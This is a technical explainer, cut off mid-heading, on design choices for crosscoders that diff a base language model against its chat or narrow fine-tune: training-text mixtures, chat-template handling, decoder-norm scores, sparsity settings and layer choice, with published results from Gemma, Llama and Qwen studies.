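# Design choices in training crosscoders that compare a base language model with its fine-tuned version

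## How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of two language models at once to find where they differ. The two are usually a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model, which is the same network after further training (fine-tuning) on dialogue. The crosscoder learns a dictionary with thousands of entries, sometimes a million. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept and shows how strongly each model represents it. Entries that are strong in one model and very weak in the other may be concepts that fine-tuning added or removed.

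Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers what changed between two versions of a file. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that it is useful for safety work because it can reveal unknown unknowns, meaning behaviours that nobody thought to write an evaluation for.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

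A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. The vector's values at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the published crosscoder work, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the vector at a layer as encoding everything the model has computed so far about the current token.

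A single entry of the vector is rarely interpretable by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all 2,304 entries. In doing so they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the residual stream encodes many human-interpretable concepts as directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls this a central conjecture of the field. The hypothesis fits the architecture because each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream is a sum of contributions, and a later layer can extract one of them by projecting onto its direction.

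A space of 2,304 dimensions has only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely has to represent more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a bit of its neighbours.

Interference is tolerable when few concepts are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Suppose one feature pushes the number up, the other pushes it down, and both are usually zero. A positive number then almost always means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. As the features become rarer, a decoder that can cut values off at zero recovers both nearly perfectly, while a purely linear decoder never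 recovers more than half the variance of either.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition in one model. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and the calculation has two steps:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes how active each latent is on this token, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent and adds up the active ones to form the reconstruction x̂. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss as

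‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation with few latents.

Nobody knows a real model's true concepts, so nobody can check the dictionary against them. A good score on the usual tests is weaker evidence than it looks, for crosscoders as well as SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests.

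### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate SAE on each model and matching up the latents works poorly. Two training runs learn different latents even when the models are nearly the same, so differences between the runs get mixed up with differences between the models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which studies successive checkpoints of one model, points out that separately learned dictionaries rule out direct comparison of their features.

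Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning a single dictionary jointly for both models. A discussion under Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) describes the procedure as running the same text through both models, taking the residual-stream vector from each, joining the two end to end, and training what is essentially an SAE on the double-length vector.

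Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this out for a base and a chat model. Let h_base and h_chat be the two activations on the same token. The encoder reads both and produces one number for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

Each latent then has two decoder directions, one per model, and the crosscoder makes two reconstructions from the same set of activations:

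ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Training reduces both reconstruction errors, h_base − ĥ_base and h_chat − ĥ_chat, while keeping few latents active. To keep few active, Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty proportional to each latent's activation times the lengths of its decoder vectors. Many later crosscoders instead use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens.

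If a latent has an activation of 3 on some token, a chat decoder vector of length 1.0 and a base decoder vector of length 0.2, it adds a vector of length 3.0 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.6 to the base reconstruction. Both models share the same activation, so any difference between them must appear in the decoder vectors.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same concept when it activates on the same data points, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues state this assumption for several layers of one model, and it also applies to two models. If fine-tuning leaves a concept's direction alone but makes the chat model apply it to new inputs, one shared activation cannot describe the change, and the crosscoder may use a separate latent for the new uses. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that their crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept that chat-tuning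 created from an old one that now activates in different places.

### Scoring a latent with Δnorm or R

The comparison itself comes down to decoder lengths. If a latent helps to reconstruct the chat model's activations and does nothing for the base model's, its base decoder should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the decoder norm difference:

Δnorm = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

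Equal decoder lengths give ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. The latent from the example, with lengths 1.0 and 0.2, gives ½(1 + 0.8/1.0) = 0.9. A latent with no base decoder scores 1, and one with no chat decoder scores 0. Minder and colleagues label latents chat-only if they score at least 0.9, base-only if they score at most 0.1, and shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6.

A latent labelled "chat-only" can still have a nonzero base decoder. When the base decoder is shorter than the chat decoder, Δnorm equals one minus half the ratio of base length to chat length, so a cut-off of 0.9 includes latents whose base decoder is up to a fifth as long as the chat decoder.

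Several other groups use a different score, the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖)

R and Δnorm are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1 and give 0.5 for equal lengths, but they differ at other values between 0 and 1. For a latent with decoder lengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, R is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, while Δnorm is 0.9. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) puts the base model's length in the numerator instead, which gives the same latent a score of 0.17. The table converts the published cut-offs for a latent whose chat decoder has length 1.0.

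| Base decoder length | Δnorm | R | Cut-off at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none (equal lengths) |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 | upper limit of "shared", Minder and colleagues |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 | upper limit of "shared", Kissane and colleagues |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | lower limit of "chat-only", Minder and colleagues |
| 0.053 | 0.97 | 0.95 | lower limit of "exclusive", Mishra-Sharma and colleagues |
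| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none (no base decoder) |

Kissane and colleagues would therefore class a latent whose base decoder is half the length of its chat decoder as shared, while Minder and colleagues would leave it outside every category. The counts for the same crosscoder also differ. Kissane and colleagues, whose code (*crosscoder model diff replication*) computes R, found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their Δnorm cut-offs and counted 265 and 98. The change of score is a likely but unconfirmed explanation, because Kissane and colleagues give no cut-off for either group of latents.

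Neither score measures direction. A latent's two decoder vectors can have equal length but point in different directions, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it differently. The standard way to check this is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Someone who examines only the latents at the two ends of the Δnorm scale will miss the shared latents with lower similarity.

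### L0, variance explained and dead latents

Three further quantities describe whether a crosscoder trained properly in the first place.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the activations the reconstruction captures:

FVE = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A crosscoder that always output the mean activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Researchers usually report FVE separately for each model, since the average could be high even if the crosscoder fit one of them poorly. Kissane and colleagues reported an L0 of 81 with an FVE of 77.9% for the base model and 77.6% for the chat model.

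FVE and L0 need to be interpreted together, because allowing more active latents per token (a higher L0) generally improves reconstruction (a higher FVE). Minder and colleagues therefore tuned their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders to an L0 of about 100 before comparing them. At that setting, the BatchTopK crosscoder reached an FVE of 88.1% for the base model and 87.0% for the chat model on held-out text, with roughly one latent in 700 active on any given token.

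A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, activates. Minder and colleagues report that 7.8% of the latents in their L1 crosscoder were dead after the first pass of training, or about 5,750 of 73,728. Their dictionary is 32 times as wide as the residual stream (an expansion factor of 32), but dead latents reduce its usable width.

### What the first crosscoder diff found

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their note on 25 October 2024 and asked readers to treat it like results from a lab meeting. Much of it concerns the layers of a single model, where a crosscoder can track one concept across layers instead of learning it separately at each one. The second application was model diffing, which compares different models.

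For that experiment they trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted relative decoder lengths, the latents fell into three clear groups: base-specific, fine-tuned-specific and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, which together made up at most 1% of the dictionary. Nearly all the shared latents had decoders that were closely aligned between the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these existing concepts in a new way.

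Some of the exclusive latents looked like what one would hope to see. For example, the base model had a latent for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, which are at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues said that they had cherry-picked the examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

Kissane and colleagues reproduced the three groups on Gemma 2 2B within days, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents. This showed that the pattern was not specific to Anthropic's models, but left its interpretation open. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to seemingly unrelated contexts. Minder and colleagues concluded that the clean three-way split in L1 crosscoders is an artefact of the training loss.

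### Two errors, and the choices that affect them

A crosscoder can make a concept that both models share look new to the fine-tuned model, which can lead researchers to overstate what fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues initially identified 3,176 latents as chat-only in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They then used Latent Scaling, a least-squares test of how much of a latent is present in each model's activations, and judged that 2,132 of these latents (67%) were not chat-only.

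A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and miss a real change. Training favours shared concepts because a shared latent reduces the loss in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that cuts the loss by 0.6 in each model saves 1.2 in total, so it beats an exclusive latent that cuts the loss by 1.0 in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the effect in synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. Every design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The problem is worst after fine-tuning on a small or specialised dataset. According to Kassem and colleagues, the changes that drive behaviour in this case contribute very little to reconstruction error, so a crosscoder can leave them out and still have an excellent FVE.

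Missed changes are probably harder to catch than false ones, because researchers can test a suspicious chat-only latent against the base model's activations but have nothing to test if the latent never formed. Reducing one error can also increase the other. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model, they recovered more of the concepts in their synthetic data that were truly exclusive to one model, but they generally also misidentified more concepts as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm. The tradeoff seems less attractive for someone who wants an accurate account of what chat-tuning did to a model.

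Nearly every setting shifts this balance, and many published settings are habits that nobody has compared with an alternative. Kissane and colleagues, for instance, say that they took their main hyperparameters from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. A practitioner meets the choices in roughly this order:

1. The training text, and how to format chat data for a base model that has never seen a chat template. A concept that hardly occurs in the text is unlikely to get a latent.
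2. The layer, and the scaling of the two models' activations. Δnorm compares lengths, so a chat model with larger activations pushes the scores of shared latents upwards.
3. The sparsity rule (an L1 penalty or BatchTopK) and the L0 to aim for.
4. The division of the dictionary: whether to leave every latent free or reserve some for one model or for both.
5. The width of the dictionary, and what to do about dead latents.
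6. The compute, memory and storage available, which in practice limit the width and the amount of training text.
7. The checks to run on the finished dictionary, including whether a simpler method would have found the same differences.

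## Choosing the training text and handling the chat template

A crosscoder learns only from the two models' activations on its training text, so the choice of text limits which differences it can find. If the text contains no requests for help with a crime, the crosscoder never receives the activations that would show how the models handle them differently.

A concept also has to occur often enough in the training text for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it, because training keeps a latent only if it reduces the reconstruction error averaged over all tokens. Suppose one latent removes 1 unit of error on one token in a thousand, and another removes 10 units on one token in a million. The first lowers the average error by 0.001 units and the second by 0.00001, a hundredth as much, even though the second latent's concept is more prominent when it appears. In batches of 4,096 tokens, the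 size that both Kissane and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues used, the rarer concept would appear in about one batch in 244.

The bias towards shared latents makes this worse for latents specific to one model, which matter most in a comparison. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that such a latent has to be unusually important to form at all, which favours frequent patterns over subtle ones.

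### Evidence from SAEs that chat text matters

The best controlled test of training text used ordinary SAEs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), by the team behind the open crosscoder replication, compares two SAEs trained on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), a collection of conversations between users and many different chatbots. All other settings were identical.

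The team then looked for a concept they already knew was in the model. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a chat model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model stop refusing. It took more than 32 latents from the SAE trained on the Pile to approximate this direction as well as a single latent from the SAE trained on chat text. One of the three Pile latents that contributed most was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

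This was hard to see from FVE alone. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81.2% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75.4%, so someone who saw only those numbers might reasonably have accepted the Pile SAE.

The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the *base* model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The team's explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, while text that merely mentions harm is common. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

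The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE per dataset and model, and did not include crosscoders. The explanation should also apply to crosscoders, since they too have a limited number of latents and minimize average error.

### Published mixtures

Most published crosscoders are trained on a mixture of web text and chat. Several use FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages.

| Study | Models compared | Training text |
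|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 200M tokens of the Pile, 200M of LMSYS |
| Minder and colleagues, main runs | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 100M of FineWeb, 100M of LMSYS |
| Minder and colleagues, medical | Gemma 2 2B chat and its medical fine-tune, Meditron3 | 50M of LMSYS, 39M of medical text |
| Minder and colleagues, reasoning | A 1.5B reasoning model and Nemotron, a version with further reinforcement learning | 50M of LMSYS, 50M of maths reasoning |
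| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | 50M of FineWeb, 50M of LMSYS |
| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrow fine-tunes and their starting models | About 180M of FineWeb, LMSYS and fine-tuning data, plus 20M of generated replies |

Minder and colleagues made two passes over their 200 million tokens in the main runs, so those crosscoders processed 400 million activation pairs, as many as Kissane and colleagues' did. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, which is also about two passes over their data.

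The equal split between web text and chat is a convention, and none of the groups that used it reports trying another ratio. The SAE experiment suggests a reason to keep some web text, because the SAE trained only on chat explained 74.2% of the variance on the Pile, against 80.8% for the SAE trained on the Pile. A crosscoder with the same weakness would reconstruct general concepts poorly in both models. Very narrow text may also lead a large dictionary to split each concept into overly specific variants, because there are few concepts to learn and latents to spare.

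The medical and reasoning runs used text from the domain of the fine-tuning instead of web text. The medical text combined instructions, worked reasoning and material from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Neither BatchTopK crosscoder produced any latents with a Δnorm of 0.9 or more. The fine-tuning may have added few new concepts, or the text may not have activated them. A run on the same models with ordinary web and chat text would help distinguish these explanations, but Minder and colleagues report only the domain mixtures.

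Kassem and colleagues tested the effect of removing one part of the training text, the data used for fine-tuning. They normally include this data when it is available, but an auditor often lacks it, so they retrained crosscoders without it for two models. One model had begun to misbehave broadly after narrow training on bad advice, and the other had been trained on false documents about an abortion vote in Kansas. They report that the same kinds of latents appeared and that the overall statistics stayed stable.

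This is encouraging for auditors, but the mixture presumably still contained replies written by the fine-tuned model, which could show the changed behaviour without the original data. The abortion result also looks less clear-cut than their summary implies. With the full mixture, subtracting the main latent's direction from the fine-tuned model's activations suppressed the false claims. Without the fine-tuning data in the mixture, the model still made the claims after the subtraction.

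### The chat template dilemma

Chat models take conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. In Gemma 2, special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and a role name after the opening marker indicates whether the user or the model is speaking. The chat model was trained on this format throughout its fine-tuning, but the base model generally was not trained on it.

A crosscoder needs activations from both models on the same tokens, so the training text must either include the chat template for both models or omit it for both. If the text includes the template, the base model has to process symbols that may mean little to it, and its activations may become abnormal. The crosscoder would then learn differences caused by the unfamiliar format. If the text omits the template, the chat model runs outside the format in which it normally behaves as a chat model, and concepts tied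 to the template may never appear.

Kissane and colleagues found that the official Gemma 2 chat template often broke the base model, so they marked speakers with the ordinary words "User" and "Assistant" instead. They considered using the template for the chat model alone, but decided against it because the two models would then have received different preceding tokens. They were unsure whether their choice was principled, and said that some chat-specific concepts might be more active on the template's special tokens.

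That suspicion was right. Minder and colleagues kept the template, and about 40% (roughly 54) of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on template tokens. In their plot, they counted a latent if more than half of its activations fell on these tokens.

Many of these latents have a clear meaning unrelated to formatting. One is active after the model has refused a request, and 96.6% of its activations are on template tokens. Another responds to requests for detailed information, with 93.3% on template tokens. Two latents respond to false statements by the user, but their shares are lower, at 16% and 47.5%. A likely explanation is that the chat model uses template tokens to gather information about the conversation before it replies. Those tokens come after the user's message, so their activations can reflect all of it.

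The SAE experiment on Qwen, which applied Qwen's chat template to all its text, is consistent with this. The three chat-SAE latents that contributed most to the refusal direction were all active on the special tokens around the end of a request. Two responded to harmful requests and one to harmless ones.

### Restoring the chat model only on template tokens

Minder and colleagues tested whether template tokens matter for behaviour, since frequent activation on those tokens does not prove that they do. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the remaining layers of the chat model, except on template tokens, where they used the chat model's own activations. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

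The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10 of each response. The first token was left out because the chat model predicts it from the last template token, where the test had already restored the correct activation.

For comparison, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 crosscoder latents with the highest Δnorm and added the more chat-specific half to the base activations, without restricting them to template tokens. Restoring only the template tokens did as well or slightly better. On the nine early tokens, adding those latents cut the divergence by about 50% compared with using base activations alone, so the template tokens seem to account for at least roughly half of the divergence there.

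If the base model's activations on template tokens are abnormal because the tokens are unfamiliar, part of that gain could come from removing those activations, regardless of any chat concepts in the replacements. The test does not separate this effect from that of the chat concepts. A substantial divergence also remains after the replacement, so much of what chat-tuning changed lies on other tokens.

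Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found politically important latents, such as one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, even though their procedure for matching text between two different tokenizers skips special tokens. Differences in knowledge and opinion may be easier to find without the template than differences in how a model manages a conversation. A base model and its chat version normally share a tokenizer, so using this matching procedure on them would discard the template tokens unnecessarily.

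Template tokens may also disturb a comparison. Dumas, Minder and Nanda applied an SAE trained on Gemma's base model to the chat model's activations and found that the latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable. They list several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and an SAE that was too small or poorly trained, but did not test which was responsible.

### Replacing special tokens in Llama

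A compromise is to keep the template's structure but replace its most unusual tokens. Minder and colleagues did this for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B because some of Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors a model first uses to represent each token). They used a double line break for the token that opens a speaker label, and four hash signs for both the token that closes the label and the one that ends a turn. Each replacement is a single token, so every turn keeps its length and boundaries.

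Their main findings about crosscoders held on both Llama models, which suggests that the substitution is workable. They do not compare it with the original template, so any harm to the results is unmeasured. If the chat model is also given the substitutes, it loses some of the signals its chat behaviour may depend on, and latents like those found on Gemma's template tokens might weaken or disappear.

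Chat templates probably disturb the base model more in some model families than in others. The SAE experiment also applied Qwen's template to the Qwen1.5 0.5B base model, and the SAE trained on those activations explained 80.1% of the variance on chat text, close to the 81.2% for the chat model. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, not whether the base model understood the format.

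### What the chat-only counts can show

Comparing the two L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B doesn't isolate the effect of the template, because they also differ in size. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs without the template, and 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) are chat-only by Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. Minder and colleagues trained theirs with the template, and 3,176 of its 73,728 latents (4.3%) are chat-only by the same cut-offs. That is 12 times as many chat-only latents and 2.7 times the share.

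Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain the lower count. Dictionary size is a serious alternative to the template explanation because a larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, which could increase even the share of latents that are chat-only. The runs also differed in web text, learning rate, initialization and L0.

The number of chat-only latents also depends heavily on choices unrelated to the training text. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same width, data and chat template. Changing the sparsity rule and its associated settings reduced the count from 3,176 with L1 to 134 with BatchTopK. Most of the 3,176 were falsely identified as chat-only, so a higher count is not obviously better.

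Each figure also comes from a single run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared just 30% of their features when only the random seed differed. That result is about which features form, not how many, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between single runs. A useful way to test the template would be to train several crosscoders with it and several without, keeping everything else fixed, and then compare the latents that pass Latent Scaling.

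### Replies written by other models

LMSYS contains replies from many chatbots, so a crosscoder trained on it is mostly trained on the chat model's activations for text that the model did not write. Minder and colleagues note that these replies are out of distribution for Gemma 2 2B. A concept that is active when Gemma writes its own answers, such as a habitual way of refusing, may be rarer in this text than in real use.

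It is unclear how much it matters whether the model being studied wrote the replies in the training text. Minder and colleagues repeated their KL experiments for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS and got results similar to those on replies that Gemma had written. But this changed only the test text, since the crosscoder was trained on LMSYS in both cases. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* proposes training on the model's own replies as future work.

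The user's messages seem to be useful training text even without the replies. In that experiment, an SAE trained only on the instructions from LMSYS, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile. However, refusal is a favourable case, because the model can often recognize a harmful request before it writes anything. Concepts about the style or content of answers depend more on the replies, so for those it makes sense to have the fine-tuned model answer some of the prompts, as Kassem and colleagues do for part of their contrastive data.

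### Sequence length, padding, first tokens and shuffling

Kissane and colleagues extracted activations from sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Kassem and colleagues also cut or padded their text to that length. Neither group reports comparing this with longer sequences. That length is probably enough for short chats, but it excludes everything later in a long conversation or piece of reasoning.

Padding means filling a short text with dummy tokens so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. The activations on these tokens should not reach the crosscoder. If a conversation of 100 tokens is padded to 1,024, about 90% of its vectors represent filler, and the crosscoder could use latents to reconstruct it. If a tokenizer uses the same token for padding and for the end of a turn, masking by token ID would also remove real template tokens, so it is safer to mask by position.

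The first token of a sequence needs separate treatment because language models often have extremely large activations there. Squared error magnifies the problem, since a vector ten times as long as usual has a hundred times the squared length. Kissane and colleagues excluded the special token that begins each sequence, fearing it would destabilize training or waste capacity. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead excluded from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. They considered this particularly important for Qwen, where some vectors were up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token.

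The length filter catches outliers anywhere in the text, but it could silently remove template tokens if these also have unusually long vectors, so it is worth checking which tokens it removes before training on chat data. Neither group published a comparison of the two methods.

Shuffling the activations matters because neighbouring tokens come from the same text. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 vectors would contain just four sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each training step would reflect only four topics. Kissane and colleagues collected activations from many sequences in a memory buffer and sampled from it at random. Shuffling also matters with BatchTopK because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of active latents. The base and chat vectors for each token must stay paired, because a mismatch would make almost everything look like a difference between the models.

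### Choices for chat, domain and reinforcement-learning fine-tunes

For a base model and its chat version, 100 million tokens each of web text and chat is a reasonable starting point, though the main evidence for it is that it has worked. The evidence on template tokens favours keeping the official template unless the base model clearly fails on it. A simple check is to compare how well the base model predicts the words of a conversation with the template and with plain speaker labels, leaving template tokens out of the score. If the template makes predictions much worse, single-token substitutes are the next option, and plain labels are the last resort. Whatever the format, reporting the share of each chat-only latent's activations that falls on template tokens lets readers judge how much of the result depends on the format. FVE should also be measured separately for each model, and separately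 on web text, chat text and template tokens.

Domain fine-tunes often avoid the template problem. Meditron3, for instance, started from Gemma's chat model, so both models in that comparison had already been trained on the chat format. A substantial share of the text should then come from the domain, as in Minder and colleagues' mixture of roughly half chat and half domain text. Adding some web text seems wise if the aim is to find unexpected side effects, because these may appear outside the domain. If the fine-tuning data is unavailable, domain prompts answered by the fine-tuned model are a plausible substitute.

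Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from a fixed set of documents. The reasoning run used a public dataset of maths solutions, and its BatchTopK crosscoder had only two latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.4, where 0 means that a latent is absent from the starting model and 1 means that it is equally present in both. The corresponding medical crosscoder had 55. A sensible but untested improvement would be to sample solutions from both models on the kinds of tasks used in the reinforcement learning, and to keep the sequences long enough to include the end of the reasoning. Behaviour that appears only after thousands of tokens, such as checking an answer or giving up on an approach, cannot get a latent if the text stops at 1,024 tokens.

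## Choosing the layer and scaling the two models' activations

After choosing the text, the practitioner must decide which layer to record from and how to scale the two models' activations. Scaling matters because a difference in activation size between the models can be mistaken for a difference in concepts.

### Most published runs use one middle layer

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues recorded the output of layer 13, and Kissane and colleagues recorded a site called "resid_pre 14". These are two names for the same vector. The software numbers Gemma's 26 layers from 0, so layer 13 is the fourteenth layer, and its output is the input to layer 14. Off-by-one errors are easy to make because some libraries list the token embeddings as entry 0 and the output of layer 13 as entry 14.

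Other groups made similar choices. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, and layer 16 of a DeepSeek model with 36. Kassem and colleagues also used a single middle layer by default.

The usual reason for choosing a middle layer is that middle layers should have the richest representations. Minder and colleagues state this expectation in a footnote, citing *Layer by Layer* by Skean and colleagues (2025). Kassem and colleagues cite both that work and Minder and colleagues, so the two justifications are not independent.

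A layer with rich representations is a good place to interpret one model, but comparing two models also requires a layer where the effects of fine-tuning are present. The earlier research that both groups cite supports choosing a later layer, because it found that fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. Minder and colleagues add that fine-tuning left the lower layers largely intact. A crosscoder trained on the output of layer 13 can only find changes that have arisen by that layer, so it would miss any difference in how layers 14 to 25 of the two models process the same input.

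This objection is serious, but it does not settle the choice in favour of upper layers. Some of the cited evidence concerns BERT, an older model that does not generate text the way a chat model does. The residual stream also carries earlier changes forward, so the two models' activations can still differ in the upper layers even if fine-tuning left those layers' weights unchanged. Upper layers are also closer to the next-token prediction, so latents there may describe the words the model is about to produce more than the concept that led to them, although nobody seems to have tested this with crosscoders.

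Steering experiments show that middle layers contain differences that affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues asked Gemma's chat model how to make cheese and added the decoder vector of a refusal latent to its activations at layer 13. A latent for harmful requests made the model begin by saying that it could not provide instructions, and one for stereotypes made it begin with a warning about stereotypes. Kassem and colleagues found latents that changed behaviour in the expected way for all ten of their narrow fine-tunes.

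Training on a middle layer is a convention with a plausible rationale, and it has worked, but neither experiment shows that it is the best choice. No published work seems to have trained crosscoders on several layers of the same base and fine-tuned models and compared what they find. Minder and colleagues list their restriction to middle layers as a limitation.

### A cheap pilot for choosing the layer

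A practitioner can measure how much the two models' activations differ at every layer before training anything. This takes one pass through each model, and the script only has to keep running totals. About 400 sequences of 1,024 tokens (410,000 tokens) should be plenty. Minder and colleagues needed 8 hours on an H100 GPU to collect activations from each model for their 200 million tokens, so at that speed the measurement takes about a minute per model.

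The raw distance between the activations is misleading, because residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. A better measure first subtracts each model's mean activation, then removes any overall difference in length, and compares what is left with the variance:

D = Σ ‖h_chat / c − h_base‖² / Σ ‖h_base‖²

Here c is the typical length of the chat model's activations divided by that of the base model's, and both sums run over all tokens in the sample. Calculating D separately for web text, chat text and template tokens makes sense because an unfamiliar chat format could produce a large D by itself.

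D can also be compared with reconstruction error, since the two are on nearly the same scale. A crosscoder with an FVE of 88% leaves 12% of the variance unexplained. If D is 0.05 at a given layer, the entire difference between the models is smaller than that error, so the crosscoder could miss most of the difference and still look well trained. Such a layer is a poor choice unless the training method gives differences extra weight.

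However, a large D does not guarantee useful latents, and after narrow fine-tuning the layer with the largest distance may not be the most important. A swap test is more closely tied to behaviour. It feeds the chat model's activations at a given layer into the base model's remaining layers and measures the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions. A low divergence means that most of what chat-tuning changed is already present at that layer. In their KL experiments, Minder and colleagues instead fed base activations into the chat model's upper layers, so their results do not measure what fine-tuning changed in those layers.

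The swap test inherently favours late layers because the final layer's output includes the effects of all the earlier ones. A sensible rule would be to choose the earliest layer at which the divergence has fallen substantially. Nobody has validated this rule for crosscoders, but it takes little compute and addresses the main objection to using the middle layer.

### What several layers would cost

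Training and analysis must be repeated for each layer. Collecting activations from several layers takes about as much computing time as collecting them from one, because each pass produces every layer's activations anyway, but storage grows with the number of layers. Minder and colleagues estimate 10 hours on an A100 to train a crosscoder, then 6 hours on an H100 for Latent Scaling and another 6 to collect the most strongly activating examples. With 16 hours for collecting activations, one layer takes about 38 GPU-hours and three layers take about 82.

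The results are also harder to use, because three separate crosscoders have three unrelated dictionaries that someone has to match up. One crosscoder could instead be trained on three layers of both models, as Lindsey and colleagues' original crosscoder was on several layers of one model. Each latent would have six decoder vectors and a Δnorm for each layer, which could show where a difference first appears. This crosscoder would need three times as many weights as a one-layer crosscoder of the same width, and none of the four groups above tried it.

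One middle layer is still the reasonable default for a first run. If the pilot shows a jump in D or a large drop in divergence at a later layer, training a second crosscoder there is probably a better use of money than widening the dictionary at the middle layer, though this too is untested.

### How unequal activations shift Δnorm

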